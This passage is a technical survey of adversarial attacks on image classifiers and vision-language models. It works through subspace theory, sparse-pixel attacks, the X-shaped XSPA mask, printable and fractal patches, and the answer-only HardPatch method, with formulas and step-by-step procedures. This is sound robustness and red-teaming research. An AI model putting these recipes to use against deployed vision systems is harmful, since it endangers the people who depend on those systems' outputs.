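Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this difference with the idea of a viable subspace. Let u(x) be the direction of the gradient at the image x, scaled to length 1. This is the direction in which the score changes fastest. Projecting u(x) onto a subspace V keeps only the part that an attacker confined to V can use, written Π_V u(x). The subspace is (α, p)-viable if

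$$\Pr\left(\|\Pi_V u(X)\|_2 \ge \alpha\right) \ge 1 - p$$

where X is a random image from the class under attack. In words, for all but a fraction p of the images, at least a share α of the gradient's length lies in the subspace. In a linear model, a perturbation of length ε in V then lowers the score at least as much as one of length αε along the gradient itself. With α = 0.1, the attacker needs at most ten times the unrestricted budget. If α is 0, because the gradient is at right angles to the subspace, no perturbation in V changes the score of a linear model at all. In the two-input example, α is 0.97 for x₁ and 0.24 for x₂.

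Dohmatob and colleagues prove that a random subspace of dimension k is viable with

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} - t, \qquad p = 2e^{-t^2 d/2}$$

for any t between 0 and √(k/d). Suppose that k is 1.76% of the 150,528 values in an image. Then √(k/d) is 0.133. If t is 0.01, p comes to about 0.001, so for about 99.9% of images and random subspaces, α is at least 0.123. In a space this large, random subspaces of the same size are nearly all equally useful, and the attacker needs about 7.5 to 8 times the unrestricted ℓ2 budget. This agrees with the formula of Fawzi and colleagues.

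An attacker who knows the model can choose a much better subspace than a random one. The method that Dohmatob and colleagues analyse collects the gradient directions at many images and computes the leading eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, which are the patterns these directions share. Let s_k be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues, which is at most 1. The subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors is viable for any α below √s_k, with p = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²). In a hypothetical case where 100 eigenvectors give s_k = 0.9, setting α = 0.5 shows that at least half of the gradient's length lies in the subspace for about 87% of images. For those images, doubling the budget makes up for the restriction. A random subspace of 100 dimensions contains only about 2.6% of the gradient's length, so the attacker needs about 39 times the budget.

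How far real gradients share patterns has to be measured, and Dohmatob and colleagues ran only small tests. They used two-layer networks on simulated data and a small network that distinguished the digit 0 from the digit 8. In each case one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and adding the corresponding pattern to every test image fooled the model at a rate that rose quickly with the budget.

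Later work on attack methods also suggests that the choice of subspace matters. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) compares two ways of building one. The attack did about as well as an ordinary baseline attack when it used a 9,024-dimensional subspace from principal component analysis, which finds the main linear directions of variation in data. It did much better with an autoencoder, a network that learns a compressed and possibly nonlinear description of data.

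*CIVA* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use a learned model of their surroundings to choose actions. The attack first runs PGD on separate video frames, each with 12,288 values, against the part of the agent that estimates how promising a situation is. It then extracts the main patterns from the resulting perturbations and confines all later perturbations to them. Many earlier subspace attacks took their patterns from image statistics or a fixed set of smooth waves, neither of which depends on where the model is sensitive.

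### Converting a mask into a whole-image budget

The linear rule makes it possible to compare a strong change to a few pixels with a faint change to all of them. The X-shaped mask of Hu and colleagues, for instance, covers 1.76% of a 224 × 224 image. That is about 883 pixels, or 2,649 of the 150,528 values. Suppose that an attack may change each of these values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equivalent ℓ∞ budget for the whole image is

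$$0.3 \times \frac{2{,}649}{150{,}528} \approx 0.0053 \approx \frac{1.35}{255}$$

Schlarmann and Hein ruined OpenFlamingo's captions with a whole-image budget of only 1/255. If the linear rule held for that model, the mask would permit an attack of similar strength. An attack that changes few pixels can therefore still be strong. Amplitude matters just as much as pixel count, so readers cannot judge an attack's strength from a paper that reports only the share of changed pixels.

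The same conversion for other cases shows how much the two quantities can trade off:

| Share of values free to change | Largest change to each value | Equivalent whole-image ℓ∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 10% | 8/255 | 0.8/255 |
| 1.76% | 8/255 | 0.14/255 |
| 1.76% | 0.3 | 1.35/255 |
| 1.76% | 1 (black to white) | 4.5/255 |
| One pixel (3 values) | 1 (black to white) | 0.005/255 |

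The mask restricts the attack very severely at an amplitude of 8/255 and moderately at 0.3. By this estimate, a single random pixel is almost useless to an attacker, so a one-pixel attack needs either a very sensitive pixel or a model that is far from linear.

A perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm can still be the weaker attack if it changes few dimensions. Changing all 2,649 values in the mask by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 15.4. Changing every value in the image by 8/255 gives only 12.2, but under the linear rule it lowers the score almost six times as much.

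The figure of 1.35/255 needs one correction that lowers it and another that raises it. Pixel values can't go below 0 or above 1, so a value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. If the values in an image were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average usable change would be about 0.255 instead of 0.3, and the equivalent budget would fall to about 1.1/255. The second correction applies when an attacker can choose where to place the mask, and so can pick values the model is more sensitive to. If the model's weights followed a bell curve around zero, the 2,649 largest would account for about 6% of the total, compared with 1.76% for a random sample. The equivalent budget would then be about 4.6/255 before the correction for clipping.

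### Where the estimate fails

The pixels in a line or patch are adjacent, and a model's sensitivity is rarely spread evenly over an image. A patch on the main object may therefore cover much more of the gradient than a random sample of the same number of pixels, and a patch on an empty sky much less. With white-box access, a researcher can correct for this by summing the gradient's absolute values inside the mask, dividing by the total for the image, and using the result in place of k/d.

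Even this correction leaves out some effects of position. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) cites a finding by Gu and colleagues that shifting an adversarial patch by a single pixel can sharply reduce its success, even though the number of dimensions stays the same. This is probably because a vision transformer cuts the image into a fixed grid of squares, so a patch that filled one square exactly extends over several after the shift.

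The rule is also unreliable when a model's design makes some inputs matter more than others. Godfrey and colleagues suggest using it to estimate the risk when an attacker can reach only some of a model's input values, such as 50 of 500, for example because only one of several sensors is exposed. That estimate is reasonable if the 50 values resemble the other 450, but a model may well depend more strongly on each value from one sensor than on each value from another, as with a camera and a microphone.

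Curvature is a more basic problem, because the linear estimate treats the boundary between two answers as flat. An attack in a small subspace has to travel further to reach the boundary, so the boundary can curve further from this flat approximation along the way. In a two-dimensional example, the model gives the wrong answer only inside a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The image is the point (1, 2), and the attacker can only move it left or right. The gradient points towards the disc, and so partly to the left. Based on the distance to the disc and the angle of the gradient, the linear estimate is that a move of about 2.8 to the left will succeed. But no move succeeds, because the horizontal line through the point passes above the disc.

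To extend their result to nonlinear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues had to assume that the boundary's radius of curvature is at least about 5·(d/m) times the distance from the image to the boundary. If the attack is limited to 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least about 500 times that distance. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional cross-sections of the boundaries of three networks. The boundaries looked nearly flat in these cross-sections, except where the regions of several classes met. The close match between the formula and the measurements is also indirect evidence that the condition usually holds.

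The guarantee that Dohmatob and colleagues prove for smooth classifiers has a similar limit. It covers only ℓ2 budgets up to αβ/L, where α measures how well the subspace aligns with the gradient, β is the gradient's minimum strength, and L is how fast the gradient can change. When the subspace aligns poorly, α is small, so the attack needs a larger budget but the guarantee covers a smaller range of budgets.

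*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) computes the most sensitive directions of networks that predict brain responses to images, and uses them as a probe of local sensitivity, "not as a literal predictor of global attack strength". For masks, this caution applies especially to large amplitudes. A change of 0.3 moves a pixel through almost a third of its range, and the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the model's behaviour that far away. The attack may be harder or easier than estimated, because the decision boundary can bend away from the image or towards it.

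The evidence for the scaling comes only from convolutional image classifiers and, in part of the work by Dohmatob and colleagues, two-layer classifiers on simulated data. No test of the scaling on vision transformers or VLMs appears to have been published. The nearest result is from Schlarmann and Hein, who tested OpenFlamingo with only the largest 60% of the pixel changes. Because they chose the pixels by the size of the change and tested only one percentage, their result cannot show whether the damage shrinks in proportion to k/d.

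## Perturbations limited to a few pixels or thin lines

An attacker can sometimes change a model's answer by altering one well-chosen pixel, although by the linear estimate a randomly chosen pixel should almost never have that effect. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) found that altering one pixel per image changed the predicted label for 68.36% of test images in the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images) and 16.04% of ImageNet test images.

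The attack needs only the model's output probabilities. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a search that starts with 400 candidates, each a list of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. Each round, the search creates a random variation of every candidate and keeps either the candidate or its variation, depending on which does more damage to the prediction. The last remaining candidate specifies which pixel to change and its new color.

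Image size accounts for much of the gap between the two results. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so under the linear rule, changing one pixel from black to white is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.25/255. This is about 49 times the equivalent change for a 224 × 224 image.

The rates also depend on how researchers run and count the attack. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates of 22.6% to 35.2% for three networks on the original CIFAR-10 images, where the attack had less freedom, and 63.5% to 71.7% on the Kaggle version. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) counts a success only if the model had classified the image correctly beforehand. It also notes that a network vulnerable to ordinary attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. This can happen because changing a pixel from black to white falls outside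 the usual ℓ∞ set. Researchers have since tried the attack on pathology slides and facial expression recognition systems, according to *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026).

### Why choosing the pixels is hard

An attacker allowed to change only one pixel can try every pixel, but there are about 10^170 ways to choose 50 pixels from a 224 × 224 image. Ranking pixels by the damage each does alone and taking the top 50 may not give the best set, because in a neural network the effect of changing one pixel depends on which others have changed. Finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee the best answer in a reasonable time for large images.

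*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises the total amount of change (the ℓ1 norm) instead of the number of changed values, which is an easier problem, and approximates the boundary between two answers by a flat surface. It moves the value with the largest weight as far as necessary, or until it reaches the limit of the brightness range, and then goes on to the next. If the image still hasn't crossed the real, curved boundary, the method makes a new flat approximation and repeats these steps.

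The easier problem can have a different solution. Suppose that the score has to fall by 0.7 and the attacker can use two values:

| Value | Fall in score per unit of change | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 |

SparseFool first moves A as far as it can go, by 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.6. It then moves B by 0.05 to lower the score by the remaining 0.1. In total, it changes two values by 0.25. Moving B alone by 0.35 would also have worked, changing only one value but by a larger total amount.

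On 4,000 ImageNet images, SparseFool changed the predicted label every time on four networks, and the median share of changed pixels ranged from 0.14% to 0.29%. As a control, Modas and colleagues randomly chose as many values as SparseFool typically changed and set each to 0 or 255. This changed the label on 9.6% to 18.2% of images, so most of SparseFool's success came from its search, but random changes alone also had a clear effect.

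The brightness limits were essential. An earlier version of the method that ignored them seemed to achieve a success rate near 100% by changing only 0.037% of the pixels. When Modas and colleagues clipped the results to valid colours, the rate fell to 13%.

SparseFool changes more pixels than an attack needs. On CIFAR-10 it changed about 11 to 13 pixels, while the search by Su and colleagues needed about two when the number of pixels was increased until the attack succeeded. However, that search was around 270 times slower, and Modas and colleagues ran it on only 100 images.

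Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, dropped gradients altogether. Their attack starts with a random set of pixels and gives each one an extreme colour, with every channel at either its minimum or its maximum. It then repeatedly swaps some of these pixels for others with new extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the right label's lead shrinks. The number of swapped pixels falls as the search goes on. They compared it with other searches that could also change 50 pixels, about 0.1% of an ImageNet picture:

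| Search | Access to the model | Error on VGG-16 (%) | Error on ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE, which changes the pixels with the strongest gradients | White-box | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| PGD₀, a version of PGD for few pixels | White-box | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| Sparse-RS | Black-box | 98.2 | 95.8 |

These figures include images that the models got wrong without any attack. Even so, an attack with no access to the weights did better than two with full access. Croce and colleagues explain that gradient methods move in small continuous steps, whereas each pixel is either selected for change or not. A failed PGD attack is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness when the limit is on the number of pixels than when it is on the size of each change.

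When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels (0.3% of the image), it fooled VGG-16 on every correctly classified image. The median number of queries was only 25, and these early tries are nearly random, so extreme changes to so few pixels evidently often fool the model with little searching.

### Groups of pixels

Scattered pixels say little about which parts of a picture matter to a model. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, therefore made the search favour whole regions. Their method, StrAttack, divides the image into square blocks, measures the straight-line length of the perturbation in each block, and adds the lengths together as a penalty:

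$$g(\delta) = \sum_{\text{blocks } G} \|\delta_G\|_2$$

At one step of the search, this penalty shortens each block's perturbation by a fixed amount and sets any perturbation shorter than that amount to zero. If the amount is 1, a perturbation of length 4 shrinks to length 3, while one of length 0.8 becomes zero. Repeating this step concentrates the perturbation in a few blocks. Other terms push the model towards a target label and keep the total change small. Xu and colleagues used ADMM, an optimisation method that splits the combined problem into parts that can each be solved with a direct formula.

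On ImageNet, StrAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack both always produced the target label in the average case. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed about 98% of the colour values, and StrAttack about 20%. But StrAttack's perturbations had about 1.6 times the ℓ2 norm, and their largest single change was 2.5 times as large. Xu and colleagues also reduced Carlini and Wagner's perturbations to the number of values StrAttack changed, and only 6.7% of them still worked. They didn't optimise the remaining values again, so this comparison understates how often an ordinary attack could succeed with that number of values.

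StrAttack can also run in two stages. The first stage finds the blocks, and the second keeps them fixed and searches again for the best values inside them, so it no longer has to solve the combinatorial problem of choosing blocks. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks (2025)* continues this work on attacks that select groups of pixels.

### Fixing the shape in advance

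A researcher can also choose the pixels before looking at the image. Croce and colleagues perturbed a frame two pixels wide around the edge of a 224 × 224 image, or 3.5% of its pixels, and still reported very high success rates. Hu and colleagues' XSPA attack applies the idea to VLMs, using two thin lines that cross in an X.

The crossing point, the two angles, the relative length and the width of the lines determine the mask. Hu and colleagues first reported that the mask covered 1.76% of the image. In the revised version of their paper, it covers 1,532 of the 147,456 pixels in a 384 × 384 image, or 1.04%. The attack only has to find three colour changes for each of these pixels, or 4,596 numbers in all. It can search for them with gradients because each number can take any value within a fixed range.

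XSPA computes the perturbation on a surrogate CLIP model by lowering a sum of four terms:

$$L = \lambda_{clip}L_{clip} + \lambda_{tar}L_{tar} + \lambda_{src}L_{src} + L_{smooth}$$

In an untargeted attack, L_clip is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. When this difference is negative, CLIP picks a wrong label. In a targeted attack, L_clip is the cross-entropy loss for the target label.

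The next two terms compare the image vector with two collections of texts, which contain labels as well as phrases typical of captions and answers. L_tar is minus the average similarity to texts about the target, and L_src is the average similarity to texts about what the picture shows. For a photograph of a dog with "cat" as the target, similarities of 0.22 and 0.20 to two cat texts give an L_tar of −0.21, and similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 to two dog texts give an L_src of 0.29. Lowering both terms moves the vector towards the cat texts and away from the dog texts. Hu and colleagues expect this shift to spoil captions and answers as well as the label.

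L_smooth penalises large changes and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels on a line. For example, it penalises changes of +0.2, −0.2 and +0.2 more than three changes of +0.2. The weights λ switch partway through the search, giving classification the most weight at first and the texts more weight later.

At each step, XSPA resizes and pads the image at random before it computes the gradient g. This makes the perturbation less dependent on the exact alignment of the pixels. It then updates a running total m of past gradients and moves the pixels according to the sign of that total:

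$$m^{t+1} = \mu m^t + \frac{g^t}{\mathrm{mean}(|g^t|)}$$

$$\delta^{t+1} = M \odot \mathrm{clip}\left(\delta^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{t+1}),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\right)$$

The update has a minus sign because the attack lowers its loss. Suppose that μ is 1 and that the scaled gradient for one colour value is 2, 2 and then −1. The running total m is 2, 4 and then 3, so the third step continues in the same direction, whereas plain PGD would reverse direction. This momentum often helps a perturbation transfer to other models. Finally, the mask M removes every change outside the X.

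### What XSPA did to CLIP encoders and VLMs

Hu and colleagues tested XSPA on 300 COCO images, with COCO's 80 categories as the possible labels. For comparison they ran three attacks that change the light or shadow in a picture. The strongest of these was the Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA):

| Encoder | Accuracy without attack (%) | Under ITA (%) | Under XSPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 46 | 30.00 |
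| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 64 | 60.67 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 84 | 63.71 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 51 | 40.67 |

XSPA lowered accuracy the most on all four encoders, but this doesn't make it the stronger kind of attack in general. Neither feasible set contains the other, because a lighting attack can't set individual pixels and XSPA can't change the lighting. Hu and colleagues call the comparison a reference point, not a strict ranking.

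The reported untargeted success rates for these images are 100% minus the accuracy, so they include images that the encoder misclassified before the attack. The effect is small. For OpenAI's CLIP, the reported rate is 59.3%, and it would be about 56.3% among correctly classified images if the attack corrected none of the earlier mistakes. The 63.71% reported for EVA-CLIP is not a possible share of 300 images, so its denominator must have been different.

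For the VLMs, GPT-4 scored how well each caption matched the picture and whether each answer was correct:

| VLM | Caption consistency: no attack / XSPA (%) | Correct answers: no attack / XSPA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 / 46.40 | 68.00 / 47.45 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 / 44.20 | 64.00 / 48.87 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 / 11.60 | 45.00 / 14.29 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 75.10 / 21.90 | 63.00 / 18.75 |
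| BLIP-2 | 74.96 / 59.00 | 54.00 / 19.78 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.50 / 40.90 | 68.00 / 44.67 |

These drops are large, but their exact sizes may be somewhat off. The question-answering scores without an attack and under the lighting attacks are all whole percentages, while none of the scores under XSPA are. That would be unlikely if every score came from the same questions, so the comparison probably mixes somewhat different question sets.

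The caption scores are also less reliable than the answer scores. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini score the same LLaVA-1.5 outputs, 60 for each task. The two judges agreed on 93% of the answers. For captions, their scores correlated at only 0.58, and GPT-4 scored about 3.3 points higher on a 30-point scale. No humans rated the outputs, and Hu and colleagues now treat the caption results as secondary evidence.

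How to interpret the VLM results also depends on which encoder the perturbations came from. According to the paper, the six VLMs use two encoders, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14, and both are among the four in the classification test. If Hu and colleagues computed the perturbations on those same encoders, the VLM results show what an attacker can do with a copy of the victim's encoder, but provide little evidence about transfer to a model with different weights.

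A stricter test in the revised paper does involve different weights. With OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, Hu and colleagues checked whether one perturbed image could push three models to a chosen target at once. They used 214 images for which neither the original caption nor at least one of the planned answers already contained the target:

| Model and task | Images on which XSPA reached the target |
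|---|---|
| Surrogate CLIP, label | 177 of 214 |
| BLIP-2, caption | 0 of 214 |
| LLaVA-1.6, at least one answer | 9 of 214 |
| All three together | 0 of 214 |

XSPA steered the surrogate to the target on 83% of the images but almost never steered the VLMs there. The paper's abstract describes "correlated semantic failures across tasks", but this test does not support that claim if "correlated" means that the failures share a target. The VLMs may have made other mistakes on the same images, which the test did not count.

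### How much the shape matters

Testing the claim that an attacker needs little geometric freedom requires separating the effect of the X from the effects of the number of pixels, the size of the changes and the quality of the search. The revised paper partly does this with tests on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which use 1,532 pixels, ε = 0.25 and 100 steps unless a test varies one of these settings.

The most informative one compares the X with a mask that adapts to each picture. Saliency Top-k picks the 1,532 pixels to which the model is most sensitive. Averaged over three runs on the same 300 images, the results were:

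| Mask | Targeted success (%) | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed X | 83.4 | 86.8 |
| Saliency Top-k | 94.4 | 94.8 |

Giving up the choice of pixels therefore reduced the attack's targeted success by 11 percentage points and its untargeted success by 8. This modest drop is the best evidence for the claim that an attacker needs little geometric freedom. But both attacks succeed on most images at this budget, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. A better search for pixels than top-k might also widen the gap. In the experiments by Croce and colleagues, choosing pixels by their gradients did much worse than a random search over positions, although that attack set the colours differently.

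Other tests suggest that the X shape is not very important. Moving its centre or changing its angles made little difference, while widening the lines or spacing the pixels more densely raised the success rate sharply. Hu and colleagues conclude that the density of the changed pixels is the dominant geometric factor, which is roughly what the linear rule predicts. The X did have the highest untargeted success rate of seven shapes with the same number of pixels, but they compared the shapes at only one step size. If they chose that step size to suit the X, the other shapes were at a disadvantage.

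The size of the changes explains much of the attack's strength. The largest was 64 of the 255 brightness steps. By the linear rule, changing 1.04% of the pixels by up to 64/255 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.66/255, not far below the 1/255 that Schlarmann and Hein needed against OpenFlamingo. XSPA's narrow mask may therefore expose much the same fragility as faint noise over the full image.

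The search also had a large influence. On the same encoder and the same 300 images, XSPA reached 70.0% untargeted success with 200 steps in the main experiment, but 86.8% with 100 steps in the later tests. More steps should normally help, so something else must have differed, such as the step size, the loss weights or ε, which Hu and colleagues state only for the later tests. Whatever the cause, an X-shaped mask allows more than 70% success. The smoothness term limits the attack further because its penalty rules out some damaging patterns. With a stronger search, a much thinner X might be enough.

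Hu and colleagues report no test in which random colour changes fill the X, so their results can't show how many of the errors come simply from having two lines drawn across the picture. Modas and colleagues' random control shows that this share can be more than negligible, although their random changes used the full brightness range and affected fewer pixels.

Attack success also varies with the dataset. Hu and colleagues ran XSPA on 1,000 images from each of three more datasets. Averaged over the four encoders, untargeted success was 56% on COCO, 63% on ImageNet-R and 95% on ImageNet. One likely reason for the higher rate on ImageNet is that it has 1,000 categories, many of them similar breeds or objects, so a small shift in the image vector more often changes the label. The success rate for a given mask therefore depends on the label set as well as the encoder.

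It is unclear whether people would notice the X. The paper's title calls the perturbations imperceptible, but Hu and colleagues write in the appendix that their evidence does not support "uniform imperceptibility", and they have not completed a study with human viewers. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the attacked images at 2.71 to 2.89 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.65 for the originals. The X scored better than Top-k on two standard measures of visual similarity and worse on two others.

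XSPA appears to be the only published attack on VLMs that confines itself to thin lines. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models (2025)* instead uses the model's attention to choose where to alter the image. It targets OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attacker knows the vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the language model, and can see which squares of the image receive the most attention. The attack pushes the features that this layer passes to the language model away from their original values. It changes each pixel by at most 4/255, which is 16 times less than XSPA, and can also limit the share of squares it alters. The altered area depends on the content of each image rather than following a fixed pattern.

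## Perturbations limited to a patch or region

A patch attack confines its changes to one small area of the image, where the attacker can replace the pixels completely. Brown and colleagues introduced such patches in 2017. An attacker could print a patch like a sticker and place it in front of a camera, which is hardly possible with faint noise spread over a whole picture. Researchers can also move a patch around an image to find out which parts a model's answer depends on.

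### From a mask to a printed patch

With M as the mask and p as the patch's own pixels, the attacked image is

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot p$$

The first term removes the original pixels under the patch, and the second replaces them with the pixels in p. These can have any colour, so there is no ε. A patch hides part of the scene and also adds a pattern that wasn't there. To tell these effects apart, a study needs a control, such as a plain or random patch of the same size in the same place.

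The attacker also has to choose the mask. *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia et al., 2025) attacks VLMs that interpret driving scenes. It first has GPT-4o pick a surface where someone could plausibly attach a patch, then gives every pixel a value that is highest at the centre of this surface and falls off around it. The mask consists of all pixels whose values exceed a threshold. During the search, a pixel's value rises if the gradient indicates that covering it would help the attack. The threshold also rises, so the mask shrinks until it reaches the intended size.

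A patch that works at one exact position and angle often fails when the camera moves. Expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the attack's loss over random changes to the patched image:

$$\min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[L(\tau(x'))\right]$$

Here τ is a random rotation, change of size, blur or change of brightness, and L is a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. At each step, the search draws a few such changes and averages the results. Suppose that an attack succeeds once it lowers the right label's lead by 1.5, and that two patches have these effects:

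| Patch | Upright | Rotated | Blurred | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A search that uses only the upright image selects patch A, which fails after any rotation or blur. Expectation over transformation (EOT) selects patch B, which works in all three cases. However, EOT prepares a patch only for the changes that the researcher simulates, so the patch may still fail if a printer can't reproduce some of its colours.

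### Why one square can affect a whole transformer

Most VLMs use a vision transformer as their encoder, and a token is the vector that it computes for one square of the image. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, base an attack on the operation that combines these tokens, which is called attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

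Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are rows of Q, K and V, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The product of one token's query and another's key is a score for how much the first token should draw on the second. The softmax function turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the sum of all the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. Information from one square can therefore reach every other square in one layer, whereas a layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby pixels.

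The weights grow exponentially with the scores, so an attacker can shift much of the weight to one token by raising its score. LLaVA-1.5's encoder divides an image into 24 × 24 squares, or 576 tokens. If all scores are equal, each token receives about 0.17% of the weight. If a patch raises the score of its own token by 6, that token's share rises to about 41%, and the same proportion of every other token's new vector would come from that square.

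A patch that exactly fills one square determines the entire initial content of that square's token. If the patch straddles four squares equally, it covers only a quarter of each, and the rest comes from the original image.

Encoders don't normally spread information this quickly. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues averaged the attention weights in BLIP-2's encoder over 1,000 ordinary images and found that up to about layer 24, tokens attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours. An adversarial patch has to override this pattern to influence the whole image in the early layers.

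### Small patches and fractal patches

PhysPatch is designed to make a model report something that isn't in the scene, such as a stop sign. Guo and colleagues optimize the patch on several surrogate encoders to move the image's vectors towards those of a picture of the target. They crop the image at random at each step, which helps the patch transfer to other models, but every crop contains the patch's centre because a crop without the patch would provide no gradient for updating it. The final patch covers about 1% of the image, and each pixel changes by at most 16/255.

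On 992 driving scenes with no stop sign, the attack had a success rate of 40.3% against GPT-4o, 26.1% against GPT-4.1 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Two older patch methods reached at most 1.9% on the same three models, so testing only those methods would have made the models seem nearly immune.

By the linear rule, changing 1% of the pixels by up to 16/255 equals changing every pixel by only 0.16/255. That is less than a sixth of the budget Schlarmann and Hein needed to ruin OpenFlamingo's captions, even with full access to the model. PhysPatch is therefore much stronger than the rule suggests, possibly because it chooses the patch's position and shape and so finds pixels that are far more sensitive than average.

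Other patch attacks do not limit the patch's colours. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, the attacker may place only one patch of limited size in a robot's field of view, but can choose its content freely.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) prescribe the shape of the patch. Their CFGPatch is a fractal made of curved triangles that repeat at three sizes, with a spiral texture inside. The attacker can set properties such as the patch's position, size, rotation, colours and opacity, but not individual pixels. Gradients are unreliable for a patch drawn this way, so Chen and colleagues use particle swarm optimisation. This method adjusts the settings of twenty candidate patches for up to 150 rounds, moving each candidate partly towards its own best settings so far and partly towards the best settings found across all candidates.

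The same shape has to fool a CLIP-type model on a colour photograph and also on an infrared version of the scene, although its texture may differ between the two. The test used 300 COCO images and 30 categories. Software produced the infrared versions from the photographs, so they are not real infrared recordings. The success rates count only pairs that the model had classified correctly in both versions:

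| Model | Random search (%) | Swarm search (%) | Swarm search without the spiral texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 54.5 | 67.8 | 56.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.2 | 77.2 | 55.6 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 50.5 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.5 | 73.9 | 64.4 |

Random search achieved at least 80% of the swarm's success on every model, but it also looks for a patch that works, so it is not a random control. Even without its texture, the patch fooled the models on more than half of the pairs, so much of its effect comes from its shape, colour and position. Some of that effect may come simply from hiding the object. The comparison for OpenAI's CLIP may be slightly uneven, since the swarm's percentages fit a total of 174 pairs and those of the random search fit 156.

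Chen and colleagues then gave the same patched images to VLMs and had GPT-5 grade the output. On the colour photographs, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 78.5 to 65.4. Across six VLMs, caption scores fell by 8 to 15 points and question-answering scores by 12 to 16. The thin X of Hu and colleagues lowered LLaVA-1.5's caption score by more, 32 points, although with a different judge. A visible patch is therefore not necessarily a stronger attack than a faint one, especially when only the faint one uses gradients. All the tests of CFGPatch were digital, so it is unknown whether the patch would still work when printed.

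### HardPatch: attacking with nothing but the answers

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, consider an attacker who sees only a model's written answers, without gradients or probabilities. Their method, HardPatch, first works out where the model is sensitive and then attacks there:

1. Split the image into a grid of 7 × 7 cells, 49 in all.
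2. Blank one cell at a time by setting its pixels to zero, and give the model the same prompt each time.
3. Compare each answer with the original answer, using the cosine similarity of their CLIP text vectors. A cell's importance is 1 minus this similarity.
4. Put random noise in the most important cell and improve it through further queries.
5. If the answer still hasn't changed enough after 100 rounds, go on to the next cell, up to a maximum of four.

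If the original answer is "a dog on a beach", blanking a cell of sky might produce an answer with a similarity of 0.98 to the original, which gives that cell an importance of 0.02. Blanking the dog's head might change the answer to "an animal on a beach", with a similarity of 0.85, so that cell has an importance of 0.15 and ranks first.

Step 4 replaces the missing gradient with trial and error. In each round, HardPatch tries K = 200 small random changes Δ_k to the noise δ. It sets φ_k to 1 if a change moves the answer in the desired direction and to 0 if it doesn't, and then updates the noise:

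$$\delta' = \delta + \frac{\sum_k \varphi_k \Delta_k}{\left\|\sum_k \varphi_k \Delta_k\right\|_2}$$

For example, if only the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) help, their sum is (1, 1), and the noise moves by (0.71, 0.71). An untargeted attack stops when the similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6, and a targeted attack stops when the similarity to the target text exceeds 0.8.

Ai and colleagues tested BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on classification, captioning and question answering, using three image sets. They mostly report average similarities instead of success rates. When the target text was "Unknown", average similarity to it rose from 0.37–0.52 without an attack to 0.80–0.88. In the untargeted attacks, average similarity to the original answer fell to 0.49–0.60. These averages are close to the thresholds at which the search stops, so they show that the search usually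 reached its threshold, but not how much more damage was possible.

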